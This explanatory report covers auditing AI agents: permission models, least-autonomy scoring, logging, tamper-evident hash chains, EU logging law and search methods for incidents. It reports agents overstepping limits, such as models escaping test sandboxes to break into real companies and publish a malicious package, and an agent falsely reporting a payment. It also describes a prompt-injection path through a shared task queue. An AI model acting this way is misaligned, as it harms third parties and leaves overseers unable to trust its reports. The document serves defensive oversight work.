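They represented a system as a table with a row for each account and a column for each resource. Each cell lists the account's rights to that resource. A fixed set of commands changes the table. Each command checks that certain rights are present and then adds or deletes rights, accounts or resources. For example, a command might let a file's owner give another account the right to read the file. The question is whether some sequence of commands, starting from the current table, could add a particular right to a cell that doesn't have it.

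The proof shows that such a table can imitate any Turing machine, an idealised computer that moves along a tape reading and writing symbols. Each account represents one square of the tape, and an "own" right links it to the next square. Other rights record the symbol on each square, the machine's position and its current state. The commands change these rights as the machine would change its tape, and create a new account whenever the machine runs past the last square. One right appears only if the machine reaches its final state. Since no procedure can determine for every Turing machine whether it will reach that state, none can determine for every table whether that right will ever appear.

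Restrictions can make the question answerable. Harrison and colleagues gave a procedure for systems in which each command performs only one operation, so that no command can both create an account and give it rights, but they considered such systems unrealistic. If no command can create accounts or resources, the number of possible tables is finite and a program can in principle search them all, though the search may take impractically long. Some designs are much easier to check. In 1976, Jones, Lipton and Snyder described a system for which the time needed grows only in proportion to the system's size, according to the chapter *Foundational Results* in the textbook *Computer Security*.

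*The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited* (Tripunitara and Li, 2006) corrected two mistaken arguments in the original paper, but those mistakes don't make a general procedure possible. The 2006 paper also proved that the question remains undecidable when asked about a particular account and a particular resource, as a reviewer would normally ask it.

A company can still get an answer about its own system, as Harrison and colleagues pointed out. If neither of the retailer's agents can grant permissions or create accounts, their rows in the table stay the same until a person changes them, so the reviewer only has to read them. This becomes difficult when an agent can pass on permissions or create sub-agents with their own credentials, unless there is a fixed limit on what they may hold.

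A reviewer who cannot predict what an agent will do can still work out what its permissions allow and assume the worst. *SoK* (2025), a survey of trust and authorisation in AI agents, holds that predicting whether an agent will take a particular action is as hard as predicting whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. Its conclusion that nobody can quantify the risk in advance doesn't follow, because assuming the worst doesn't require that prediction.

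The 1976 table leaves out how agents influence each other, so a reviewer has to examine that too. For example, when the refund agent's task leads the maintenance agent to delete records, the refund agent causes a change to the database without ever acquiring the right to make it.

### Parisel's theory of least autonomy

Parisel's July 2026 paper proposes a way to find and rank such influence. Least privilege limits each account's permissions, and "least autonomy" also limits what agents can do through one another. The method gives every pair of actions a number that Parisel calls a blast radius. This number measures how far apart two resources are in the organisation, not how much damage an agent could do.

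The calculation starts with a tree of the company's resources. The whole company is the root, at depth 0. Departments are at depth 1, any smaller units come below them, and individual resources are the leaves. For any two resources, the reviewer finds their lowest common ancestor, the smallest unit that contains both, and notes its depth, D. The basic distance between the two resources is 2^(−(2D + 1)), which is 1/2 if their lowest common ancestor is the root, 1/8 if it is at depth 1 and 1/32 if it is at depth 2. Two actions on the same resource have a distance of zero.

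The reviewer then labels the units and resources in the tree. A label records whether the unit or resource matters for gatekeeping (approving access) or for access itself, and whether the risk concerns confidentiality, integrity (the correctness of data) or both. Each label has a multiplier.

| Role | Neither risk marked | Confidentiality or integrity | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | Not allowed | Not allowed |
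| Gatekeeping | 1.10 | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| Access | 1.20 | 1.75 | 2.00 |

A resource inherits the labels of every unit above it. If a department has a gatekeeping label for confidentiality and a resource inside it has one for integrity, the resource counts as both and its multiplier rises from 1.35 to 1.50. For a pair of resources, the reviewer takes the larger of the two multipliers, F, so the full distance is

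d = F × 2^(−(2D + 1)).

Each step down the tree divides the basic distance by four, and the multipliers differ by at most a factor of two. So a sensitive pair inside one department never scores higher than an ordinary pair that meets only at the root.

Suppose the retailer has two departments, Sales and Technology. Sales contains the support mailbox, outgoing email, the customer database, the task queue and the refund ledger, where the payment system records refunds. Technology contains the production database. False entries in the ledger or the production database would do harm, so both have the access label with integrity, and F is 1.75. They meet only at the root, which gives 1.75 × 1/2 = 0.875. If both were in one department at depth 1, the result would be 1.75 × 1/8, or about 0.22.

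To connect two agents, Parisel requires a meeting as well as the distance condition. Two agents meet when one can write to a resource that the other can read, or when they can message each other directly. A shared resource gives influence in one direction, from writer to reader. Parisel counts direct messages as influence both ways, because even a reply can contain instructions. The refund agent writes to the task queue and the maintenance agent reads it, so they meet there.

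The strength of the possible influence is the largest distance between anything the first agent can write and anything the second can read. For agents that message each other, it is the largest distance between any of their actions. Here the largest distance is 0.875, between the refund ledger and the production database. No data needs to pass between the two. The queue connects the agents, and the distance measures how far apart the resources linked by that connection are.

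Next the company chooses a threshold, θ. The reviewer draws an arrow from one agent to another if they meet and the influence is at least θ. The arrows form a graph of influence between agents. Parisel's worked example uses θ = 0.21875, the distance between a sensitive resource in Finance and one in Engineering. With that threshold, an arrow runs from the refund agent to the maintenance agent.

For each agent, the reviewer then follows the arrows to find every agent it can influence, directly or through others, and adds their actions to its own. Parisel calls this combined set of actions the agent's effective autonomy. The refund agent's own resources are all in Sales and are at most 0.22 apart. Adding the maintenance agent's actions raises the largest distance to 0.875.

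A system satisfies least autonomy if it meets three conditions:

- No agent's effective autonomy contains two actions further apart than a separate limit, which is 0.5 in Parisel's example.
- The company has explicitly allowed every arrow.
- No two agents can combine in a way the company's policy rules out. This covers an approver that can influence the agent whose access it approves, an agent that can influence its own approver, and influence that connects areas the company wants to keep apart.

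The retailer fails the first condition, because 0.875 exceeds 0.5. The maintenance agent would exceed the limit even without the refund agent, because it reads a queue in Sales and changes a database in Technology. The retailer also fails the second condition unless somebody has approved the arrow. The third condition depends on whether the retailer has a policy of keeping payments and production apart.

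### What the number leaves out

The arrow means that influence is possible under the current permissions, but the maintenance agent may ignore every suspicious task. A score of 0.875 doesn't mean that the refund agent has an 87.5% chance of causing harm, or that it could destroy that share of anything. Parisel's model also doesn't account for time, the order of steps or approvals that expire.

The score doesn't reflect how severe an operation is. An agent that could read and delete the entire production database, and do nothing else, would score zero, because both actions apply to one resource. *Scoring Azure permissions with metric spaces* (Parisel, 2025) used the same basic distance for accounts in Microsoft's cloud, but doubled it for an account that could both read and write at the broadest level where it held permissions. The 2026 version drops that adjustment and leaves a scale of severity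 to future work. The score also excludes financial loss and service interruptions, so the refund agent would score the same with a limit of $200,000 per refund as it does with $200.

The multipliers and the threshold are policy choices. If the retailer also marked the production database as confidential, the multiplier would be 2.00 and the distance 1.0. If it kept the multiplier at 1.75 and set θ at 0.9, the arrow would disappear, although the refund agent could still write to the queue and the maintenance agent would still read it. Parisel asks companies to choose θ independently of what their agents currently hold and to record why they chose it, which at least makes it harder to adjust the threshold until the report shows no problems.

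The distances also depend on the choice of tree. A reorganisation that put the ledger and the database in one department would cut the distance between them from 0.875 to 0.22 without removing any permissions. *A Geometry-Grounded Data Perimeter in Azure* (2025) describes software that calculates distances over several alternative trees, for instance during a merger, and keeps the smallest result for each pair. A cautious reviewer would want the largest. The paper still recommends going back to the original tree, because the combined distances can break a mathematical rule that the method relies on.

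Parisel tested the theory only on an invented company and lists the choice of thresholds and the precision of the results as future work. For now, the graph of arrows is probably more useful than the numbers. A reviewer can use the graph to see which pairs of agents to examine, and the numbers to help decide which pairs to examine first.

### Attack graphs and combination rules

Security specialists have long used attack graphs to trace how an intruder could move through a network in several steps. As *Thinking in Graphs* (2026) explains, each node is a state of the system, a condition or a privilege, and each edge is an attacker's action that leads from one node to another. Phillips and Swiler introduced the approach, and later researchers automated it and extended it to large companies.

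An attack graph for the retailer might begin with a stranger who can send email. The next nodes would be the refund agent reading the stranger's text, a false task in the queue, the maintenance agent accepting it, and altered records in the database. Each edge has preconditions that the reviewer can check. If the queue accepts only requests to correct a postcode, for instance, the path to deletion ends there. Parisel's graph would still show the arrow, because it depends only on whether the agents meet and how far apart their resources are, but it needs much less information about each step.

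Willison's and Meta's rules take even less work, since a reviewer can apply them to an agent in a few minutes. They also catch problems that Parisel's model misses. The refund agent breaks both rules, but its own permissions span only 0.22 in the model, because the model has no label for material written by strangers and the agent's resources are all in one department.

The rules can fail in the opposite case. The maintenance agent can access and change a sensitive system, but it appears to satisfy Meta's rule because it reads only an internal queue. But that queue may contain a stranger's words, passed on by the refund agent. A reviewer will see this only by tracing who can write to the queue, which is the kind of link Parisel's graph records.

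Language models are unreliable at tracing these paths. When Santra and colleagues gave models an agent's code, the models usually identified where a secret started and where it left the system, but 40% of the time they failed to reconstruct the full sequence of steps in between. The researchers' program, which follows the data through the code and uses a model only for narrower judgements, failed 7% of the time. It took about a minute and cost $0.77 per agent, but it needs the source code, which a company may not have for tools it buys.

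A reviewer could use these methods in stages, first applying Meta's rule to every agent, then drawing arrows between agents that share a resource or exchange messages, and finally building an attack graph only for the paths that could lead to serious harm. The retailer's first attack graph should cover the path from the support mailbox to the production database, starting with the kinds of task the maintenance agent will accept from the queue.

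## Records: what a log must contain to show what an agent did

An attack graph shows how a stranger's email could lead to altered records in the production database. To find out whether that has ever happened, the retailer's reviewer needs the agent logs, and needs them to be detailed enough to reconstruct an action weeks later. For any action, the reviewer should be able to establish:

- which agent acted, and which version of which model was choosing its actions
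- for whom it acted
- which permission it used
- what it had read beforehand
- what it asked the tool to do, and what the tool did
- who approved the action, if anyone did

Goli (2026), in *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer*, asks for much the same evidence, plus the permissions in force when the agent acted. If an administrator widened an agent's permissions on Monday and narrowed them on Friday, today's settings won't explain what the agent did on Wednesday.

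### One refund, field by field

A record that meets these requirements is longer than most companies would expect. The table shows one for the customer with the broken lamp.

| Field | Value | What the reviewer can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 3 September 2026, 10:42:07 UTC | When the call took place |
| Agent and owner | Refund agent; head of customer service | Which agent acted, and whom to ask about it |
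| Model | Supplier's name and exact version number | Whether the action came before or after a model change |
| Instructions | Version 12 | What the retailer had told the agent to do |
| Acting for | Customer on order 70318 | Whose request started the work |
| Account | The refund agent's own service account | Whose credentials the payment system checked |
| Permission | Payment system, refund up to $200 | What made the call possible |
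| Inputs | Email 88120, one photograph, order record 70318, with times of retrieval | What the model had read |
| Tool call | Refund, order 70318, $64, original card | What the agent asked for |
| Access decision | Allowed under payment rule 5 | Which check the call passed |
| Approver | None required | Whether a person agreed to it |
| Result | Accepted, payment reference 55190 | What the payment system did |
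| Task and step | Task 9021, step 3, following step 2 | Which other records belong with this one |
| Previous record's hash | A string of 64 characters | Whether anyone has altered the log |

The approver field should contain "none required" because a blank could also mean that the logging failed. The access decision needs its own entry. Goli wants a separate layer of software to make that decision and record it with the policy version it applied, so that the evidence doesn't depend on the model's account of why the action was allowed. The log still doesn't show whether the claim was genuine, but the inputs field identifies the email and photograph the reviewer needs to check.

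The retailer can't produce this record alone. The developer of the agent's software has to make the fields available, and ideally also the plans the model generated but didn't carry out. The retailer has to switch on the logging, protect the results and assign someone to receive alerts. If several agents work together, whoever runs the coordinating software has to keep their records connected.

### Four kinds of log

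Companies often say that they "log everything" when they keep one of four quite different kinds of record.

| Kind | Who or what writes it | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application log | The agent's controlling program, or the software behind a tool | The calls, arguments and results that the developer chose to record | Anything the developer did not think to record |
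| Cloud activity log | The platform that hosts the data or service | That an account performed an operation on a resource at a certain time | Who asked for it, what led to it, and whether a person or an agent was using the account |
| Full transcript | The controlling program | Everything the model received and everything it wrote | Whether outside systems really did what their replies indicated |
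| Agent's own summary | The model | That the model wrote this account of its work | Whether any of it happened |

The August export of 200,000 customer records shows why a reviewer needs more than one of these. The database's activity log shows that the refund agent's account exported the records, but the complaints about the faulty lamp appear only in the transcript. The agent's summary might have read "checked for other affected customers", which is true but would not have raised concern. A summary can also be false. If a refund fails because the payment system times out, the model may still close the task by reporting that it has paid the customer, and the reviewer has to check the payment system's own log to find out whether it did.

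Cloud platforms often log changes to settings by default but leave logging of individual reads switched off because reads are so numerous. A reviewer who finds no sign that an agent read a file should check whether the platform was recording reads at the time.

The agent's supplier may also keep several logs that cover different things. Clinton reports that Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent for office work, can send the company's security system a record of each tool call: the tool's name, the connected service, the parameters, whether the call succeeded, how long it took, the user's identity and details of the session. That covers perhaps half the fields in the refund record. But in July 2026 Cowork's activity did not appear in Anthropic's formal audit logs, so an auditor who asked only for "the audit log" would have seen none of Cowork's actions. Goli notes that a logging standard doesn't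 prove that anybody captured the relevant events. An auditor can check by having the agent perform a harmless action at a known time and then looking for it in each log.

### What written reasoning can establish

Many models write out some reasoning before they make a tool call, and a transcript may include it. Clinton's team read this text after its incident-response agent unexpectedly asked another agent to write a fix. Clinton paraphrases part of it as "The human is not here. What if I fixed the problem?" Reading it helped the team find where in the incident the agent had changed course and gave them a possible explanation to examine.

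A log of a model's written reasoning doesn't prove why the model acted. A model generates its reasoning in the same way as the rest of its text, and nothing in the system checks that reasoning against the computation that produced the tool call. Experiments by Anthropic suggest that written reasoning does not always reflect what led to a model's answer. For example, a log can show that the model wrote that no human was present and then contacted the other agent, but this doesn't establish that it contacted the agent because no human was present.

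A reviewer can still use the reasoning as a lead. Suppose the refund agent had written in August that exporting the whole customer list would be quicker than checking complaints one at a time. The reviewer could check the tool calls for slow individual lookups just before the export. The retailer could also repeat the task several times in a test system, with fast lookups in half the runs, and see whether the exports stopped in those runs. Either result would be better evidence of the cause than what the model wrote. It is more dangerous to conclude that the agent did nothing wrong because its reasoning contains nothing suspicious, since the model may have left the relevant reasons out.

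Reasoning may also be missing or incomplete. Some agents don't keep it, and a supplier may return only a summary, when even the full text is an uncertain guide. The logged inputs, calls and results therefore have to be enough to show what the agent did without it.

### Borrowed credentials and separate logs

Suppose the refund agent had no service account and used the login of Maria, a customer-service clerk. The payment system's log would show that Maria refunded $64 at 10:42. If Maria also issues refunds by hand, the reviewer can't tell from that log which ones were hers. Speed might identify some of the agent's refunds, since a person can't enter sixty a minute, but a single odd refund at an ordinary hour would remain ambiguous.

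If the agent has to act on Maria's behalf, the credential should identify both of them, and every system that receives it should log both names. If those systems log only Maria's name, the agent's own application log might still show which actions the agent took, provided it recorded every call. But the reviewer would then depend on the least independent source for the most important fact, and have nothing to check it against.

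Sub-agents cause a different problem when they keep their own logs. Suppose the refund agent starts a sub-agent to examine photographs of damage. The main log records "damage confirmed", and the sub-agent's log records a photograph of a cracked lamp but no task number. The reviewer can match the two entries only by time. If the retailer is issuing one refund a second and the logs' clocks differ by two seconds, the reviewer can attach the photograph to the wrong customer. Nobody can then say which evidence supported which refund, or what the refund agent had told the sub-agent to look for.

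To fix this, the system should create an identifier when the customer's email arrives and pass it to every agent and tool that works on the request. Each record should also name the step that led to it. At the retailer, the identifier should also pass through the task queue, so that if the maintenance agent deletes a group of records, the reviewer could trace the deletion back to the task, the refund agent and the stranger's email. Without the identifier, the reviewer could trace it only to a task that "the refund agent" added.

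The log also needs to include messages between agents. Goli cites an investigation of a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigators found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorized message board. A log that covered each agent separately would have left out much of how the agents influenced one another.

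### Protecting the log from alteration

An agent that can edit its own log can remove evidence, either on an attacker's instructions or while tidying up old files. Anyone with administrator access to the agent's machine can do the same. The usual protection is to send each record immediately to storage under a different account, where the agent has no permission to change or delete anything.

The program that passes calls between the model and the tools, or the tool that receives the call, should write the log entries. If the model adds them through a logging tool, it can't erase earlier entries, but it can add false ones or leave some out.

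Companies can make alterations detectable with a hash chain. A hash is a short string that a fixed calculation produces from some data. SHA-256, a common method, produces 64 characters from a record of any length, and a change to one digit of the record gives a completely different result. In a chain, the calculation for each record also includes the hash of the record before it:

Hₙ = hash(recordₙ, Hₙ₋₁)

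A toy hash chain can be checked by hand. Each record contains only a refund in dollars. Its hash is the last three digits of the sum of 7 times the previous hash and 13 times the refund. For the first record, the previous hash counts as 0.

| Record | Refund | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $40 | 7 × 0 + 13 × 40 = 520 | 520 |
| 2 | $180 | 7 × 520 + 13 × 180 = 5,980 | 980 |
| 3 | $25 | 7 × 980 + 13 × 25 = 7,185 | 185 |

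Suppose somebody changes the second refund to $18 to hide a large payment. The calculation now gives 3,874, so the hash should be 874, but the log still has 980. If the culprit replaces 980 with 874, the third record no longer fits, because its hash should now be 443 instead of 185. Deleting the second record fails as well, since the third would then follow 520 and need a hash of 965. (The toy rule is easy to cheat, as a refund of $1,180 gives the same hash as one of $180. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different records with the same SHA-256 hash.)

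But a culprit who can rewrite the whole log can recalculate every hash and leave a valid chain ending in 443. Removing the third record also leaves a valid chain, ending in 980. To detect either change, the retailer needs a copy of the latest hash, 185, stored where neither the agent nor its administrators can change it. Records written since the last copy are not protected. If the retailer copies the hash once an hour and the agent is working at full speed, the records of up to 3,600 refunds are unprotected at any time.

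A hash chain cannot reveal an event that was never logged or an entry that was false when the program wrote it. If the refund agent issued a payment outside its controlling program, for instance through a web browser, every hash would still match. To find either problem, a reviewer has to compare the log with a record that another system keeps. If the payment provider lists 61 refunds for a morning and the agent log lists 60, the log is missing one.

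### How auditable published agents are

There is little systematic evidence on how well existing agents keep such records. Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *AgentRiskBOM*, offer one measurement from 13 open-source agents, including Aider, AutoGPT and Cline. They propose a "bill of materials" that lists an agent's tools, permissions, approvals, memory and logging in a fixed format, much as software companies publish lists of components. They wrote 52 risk scenarios in 14 categories and checked whether the format included the fields a reviewer would need to notice each risk. For missing audit logs, those fields cover prompts, tool calls, retrieved documents, approvals and anything the agent writes to its memory.

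They then gave each agent an auditability score out of 100, which combined:

- what the agent logs
- whether the logs resist tampering
- how long the logs last
- whether anybody controls changes to the agent's prompts
- whether tool descriptions have hashes, so that a reviewer can detect a substituted description
- whether there is information about where the agent's components and the inventory came from

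Coding agents had the highest average, at 34.6. Retrieval agents, which answer questions from documents they look up, had the lowest, at 21.0. Systems of several agents came in between. Dutta and Moharir conclude that many current agents have considerable authority without enough records to reconstruct an incident reliably.

These scores are based on documented configurations, and nobody ran the agents and tried to reconstruct an incident from the logs. An open-source project usually comes without the protected storage that a company might add, so a well-run deployment could score far higher than 34.6, and a careless one could do worse than its documentation suggests. The 13 agents were also split into three groups, so each average covers only a few cases, and the ranking of coding agents above retrieval agents seems much less certain than the finding that all the averages were low. A single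 total doesn't show which element is missing, so a reviewer would learn more from six separate answers.

The format may be more useful for noticing changes. Dutta and Moharir made 33 changes to the agents' entries, including switching off logging and removing approval steps, and their software detected all of them. The test was easy because each change altered a field that the software compares. Still, people can easily overlook disabled logging in a busy release, and an automatic comparison would catch it if the entries are accurate.

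### Logging duties under European law

The European Union's AI Act requires logs only for systems it classes as high-risk. These are mainly safety components of products covered by the laws in its Annex I, and systems for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, education and biometric identification. A retailer's agent that issues refunds for broken lamps almost certainly falls outside both categories, but one that ranks job applicants would probably be in scope.

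*Article 12* of the EU AI Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and significant modifications, and monitor the system in use. The article specifies minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, where the log must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. The Act contains no equivalent of the refund record for other kinds of high-risk agent.

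The Act sets separate rules on how long to keep the logs. The provider, which develops the system or puts its name on it, must keep the logs under its control for at least six months, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 19*. The European Commission's *Article 26* gives the same minimum for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Both rules require longer if the system's purpose calls for it, and other laws, particularly on data protection, can override them. Financial institutions keep the logs as part of their records under financial services law. The phrase "under their control" could matter a great deal to a company whose supplier hosts the agent and hands over only a monthly summary. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 18 Documentation Keeping* shows that the ten-year period mentioned in some compliance plans applies to a list of technical documentation and similar papers that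 does not include logs.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's 2026 Digital Omnibus regulation postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. Systems already in use by the new dates come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The regulation also narrowed the definition of a safety component to exclude systems used solely for purposes such as convenience or service efficiency, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. It did not change the logging and retention articles.

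The delay was partly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by then. Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) reported in June that an international standard on AI logging had reached its final draft and a related European one was open for comment. CEN-CENELEC lists 14 June 2027 as the publication date for *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, the European version of the logging standard. If that date holds, companies will have less than six months to apply it before the first duties begin.

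Companies may find it harder to prove that they retain logs than to retain them. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, written for the original deadline, says that most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often can't show that the policies cover their particular AI systems, or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs. A reviewer can test this in an afternoon by asking for the complete record of one action from five months ago.

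### Full transcripts and privacy

A full transcript of the refund agent's work is the most useful log for a reviewer, but also the most intrusive. It contains customers' names, addresses and photographs of their homes, along with anything else they put in an email. Keeping all of it gives the retailer a second copy of its customer data, in a system designed for security staff to search. European data protection law lets companies keep personal data only for as long as their purpose requires, and the possibility that an auditor may someday want it is a weak purpose.

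A company that hasn't discussed whether to log the content of prompts may end up with the supplier's default. Clinton notes that Claude Cowork includes this content by default in the stream it sends to a company's security system, while Claude Code leaves it out unless the company asks for it. Clinton advises companies to discuss privacy before turning the stream on.

Removing personal details from transcripts reduces the intrusion, but it can also remove evidence. A prompt injection might sit in a customer's signature or a photograph's caption, which redaction software is likely to delete. Keeping transcripts only briefly can lose evidence too. If the retailer keeps them for 30 days and reviews the agent every 90, the reviewer can read only the last third of the period. Some incidents also take months to come to light. Goli mentions an OpenAI agent that got into non-public files on an Australian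 government portal on 18 June, which the responsible agency heard about 84 days later, on 10 September.

As a reasonable compromise, the retailer could keep the structured record of each refund for a year or more, identifying orders and emails by number instead of copying their contents. It could keep the transcripts for perhaps four months, in storage that only a few named people can open. Four months covers a quarterly review with a month to spare. If an incident comes to light, the retailer can exempt the relevant transcripts from deletion.

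If the retailer's hash chain includes the text of each email, deleting one customer's email on request makes every later check fail. Including only a hash of each email lets the retailer delete the text without breaking the chain. If the customer later produces the original, the reviewer can hash it to confirm that it is the email the agent read. The hash may itself count as personal data, though, and anyone could recover something short and guessable, like a phone number, by hashing every possible number until one matched.

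## Searching the records: how reviews find incidents and why they miss them

Suppose the retailer's two agents produce a million log records in a quarter, most of them from the maintenance agent's routine database work. A reviewer who spent thirty seconds on each record would need 8,333 hours, or more than four working years. So the reviewer has to choose which records to read, or have software choose them, and each way of choosing tends to miss particular kinds of incident.

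### Random samples

The simplest method is to have a program pick records at random. This gives a fair estimate of how common a problem is, as long as every record has the same chance of selection. The first thousand records of the quarter, or a thousand that the agent's owner picks, don't meet that condition.

A reviewer who reads 1,000 random records and finds nothing wrong can conclude, with 95% confidence, that no more than about 0.3% of all the records are bad. If a share p were bad, the chance of drawing 1,000 good ones would be (1 − p)^1,000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%. A log of a million records could therefore still contain about 3,000 bad actions. When every sampled record is clean, auditors can estimate this upper limit by dividing three by the number of records sampled. For 10,000 clean records, the limit is about 0.03%, or 300 in a million.

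The result is weaker for any one kind of action. If 20,000 of the million records are refunds, a sample of 1,000 will contain only about 20 of them. Even if the reviewer finds nothing wrong in those 20, almost 14% of all refunds, or nearly 2,800, could still be bad. A reviewer who cares most about refunds should draw all 1,000 records from the refunds. If none of those were bad, the upper limit would fall to about 60 bad refunds.

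Catching a rare incident takes a much larger sample. If ten of the million records are bad and the reviewer reads a random share f of the total, the chance of seeing at least one bad record is about 1 − (1 − f)^10. To make that chance 95%, f has to be 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26%. The table shows the same calculation for other numbers of bad records.

| Bad records in a million | Random records to read for a 95% chance of seeing one | Time at 30 seconds each |
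|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1,000 | 8 hours |
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 25 hours |
| 100 | 29,500 | 246 hours |
| 10 | 259,000 | 2,160 hours |
| 1 | 950,000 | 7,900 hours |

The refund agent's bulk export in August belongs in the bottom row. It exposed all 200,000 customer records to possible theft, but it was a single action, so a random sample of 1,000 log records would have had a one-in-a-thousand chance of including it.

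These figures also assume that the reviewer recognises every bad record. If a reviewer notices only 80% of bad records, 1,000 apparently clean records are consistent with about 3,700 bad ones in a million. Many bad actions are hard to recognise out of context, because the record of a $64 refund looks the same whether or not the lamp was broken. Sampling whole tasks is therefore usually better than sampling single records.

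### Rules and classifiers

A targeted search checks every record but shows the reviewer only those with a suspicious feature. The simplest kind uses written rules. The retailer could search for any database operation that returned records for more than ten customers, any refund larger than the order, and any deletion that began with a task from the refund agent. The first rule would have found the August export in seconds.

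A rule works only if somebody has thought of the problem, the log contains the relevant field, and the search covers the right records. If the agent had looked up the 200,000 customers one at a time, the ten-customer rule would have found nothing. The reviewer could add a rule that flags a high number of lookups in an hour, but only after imagining that the agent might split up its lookups.

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to score how suspicious a record is. It can detect combinations of features that nobody wrote a rule for, but it tends to produce many false alarms when real incidents are rare. Suppose it catches nine of the ten bad records in the million and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones. The reviewer receives nine bad records and about 10,000 good ones, so about one flag in 1,100 is correct. Raising the score needed for a flag would shorten the list but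 would probably lose some of the nine.

### A second AI model as reader

A company can also give the transcripts to another AI model, with written instructions on what to look for. Unlike a rule, the model can check whether the claim in a customer's email seems to support a refund. It can also read far more transcripts than any audit team could.

A model's accuracy on a balanced test can be a misleading guide to how well it will review logs. The judging model in Zhang and colleagues' study matched a human on 97 of 100 verdicts, which is accurate enough to estimate a rate of overstepping near 19%. But a model that misjudged 3% of a million records would give 30,000 wrong verdicts, far more than the number of real incidents in most logs.

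Companies therefore tend to screen in stages. A search that costs little to run covers every record, a more expensive reviewer examines what the search flags, and people read what the reviewer passes on. Suppose each stage keeps 90% of the bad records it receives.

| Stage | Records examined | Records flagged | Bad records still in the flagged set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and classifier | 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 9 of 10 |
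| AI reader | 20,000 | 200 | About 8 |
| People | 200 | The confirmed incidents | About 7 |

A person needs about 33 hours to review the 200 records at ten minutes each. The case for targeted search is that a single bad record has about a 73% chance of reaching the end of this process, compared with a 1 in 5,000 chance of appearing in a random sample of 200.

The calculation assumes that each bad record gets through independently of the others. If all ten come from the same unexpected behaviour, a single gap in the rules can discard them all, and no later stage can recover them. Sampling the discarded records helps only a little. If 1,000 random records from the discarded 980,000 are clean, the full set could still contain about 2,900 bad ones. A better test is to plant known bad records and count how many reach the end, although planted records can only represent problems somebody has already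 imagined.

Screening can also discard records because of where they came from. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes Anthropic's search for misuse during a gap in its safeguards. The company had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people sent in the affected period, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 came from red-teaming exercises, in which testers deliberately try to get harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

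The Next Web reports a footnote in which Anthropic acknowledges that, before April 2026, a hostile person could probably have got a job at one of its vendors, for example as a red-teamer. Red-teaming transcripts could therefore have included real misuse, although setting them aside seems reasonable because testers are supposed to make alarming requests. Checking a random sample was a sensible precaution, but the sample was small. If about 9% of the 378 red-teaming transcripts had been real misuse, a sample of 30 would have missed all of it about one time in twenty.

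### Anthropic's search of 141,000 transcripts

In July 2026 Anthropic began a much larger search, prompted by OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the search in unusual detail. Two days after the disclosure, the company started checking its own tests for cases in which Claude had reached the internet from an environment that should have been sealed.

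The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Claude was told in the prompts that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that built the tests.

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and within a day had identified three incidents, in which Claude gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations:

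- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached several hundred rows of live data. This happened in four separate runs.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen systems ran it during the hour or so it was available, and Claude used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's systems.
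- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the company was real.

Searching for signs of internet access was a better choice than reading a random sample, because the incidents accounted for only six runs, or about one in 23,500. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had a 4% chance of including any of them, and Anthropic would have had to read about 55,000 for a 95% chance. Each run also lasted between 10 and 34 hours, too long to read in thirty seconds.

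Nobody had reported these incidents before the search. The earliest dated from April, and the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the time of its report had not noticed anything. A company that relies on complaints from the people its agents have harmed could take a long time to discover such incidents.

### The batch that the search missed

In August, Anthropic was gathering transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models and had agreed to investigate the incidents. Staff came across a set of transcripts that the July search had missed, from tests that also had internet access. They scanned the set and found a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into third parties' systems in January.

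Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) attributes the miss to the search method. To cover so many transcripts quickly, the July review had used an "agentic search", in which an AI agent did the searching. The July report described its 141,006 runs as those where Claude could have obtained internet access, whereas the September report describes them as those where Anthropic *believed* it could have. The difference matters because a reviewer who examines every record on a list still knows nothing about the records left off it. The gap came to light only through a different task, which collected transcripts for a different reason.

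Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. These included all transcripts from its Frontier Red Team (a group that tests for dangerous capabilities), as well as transcripts from many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity, training environments and sub-agents. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses and public IP addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%. Claude then reviewed those, which would have taken a person about 77,000 hours at thirty seconds each.

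The wider scan found the four known incidents again, and Anthropic reports that it found no others of similar or worse severity. This is much stronger evidence than the July search, mainly because the company no longer relied on its beliefs about which tests had internet access.

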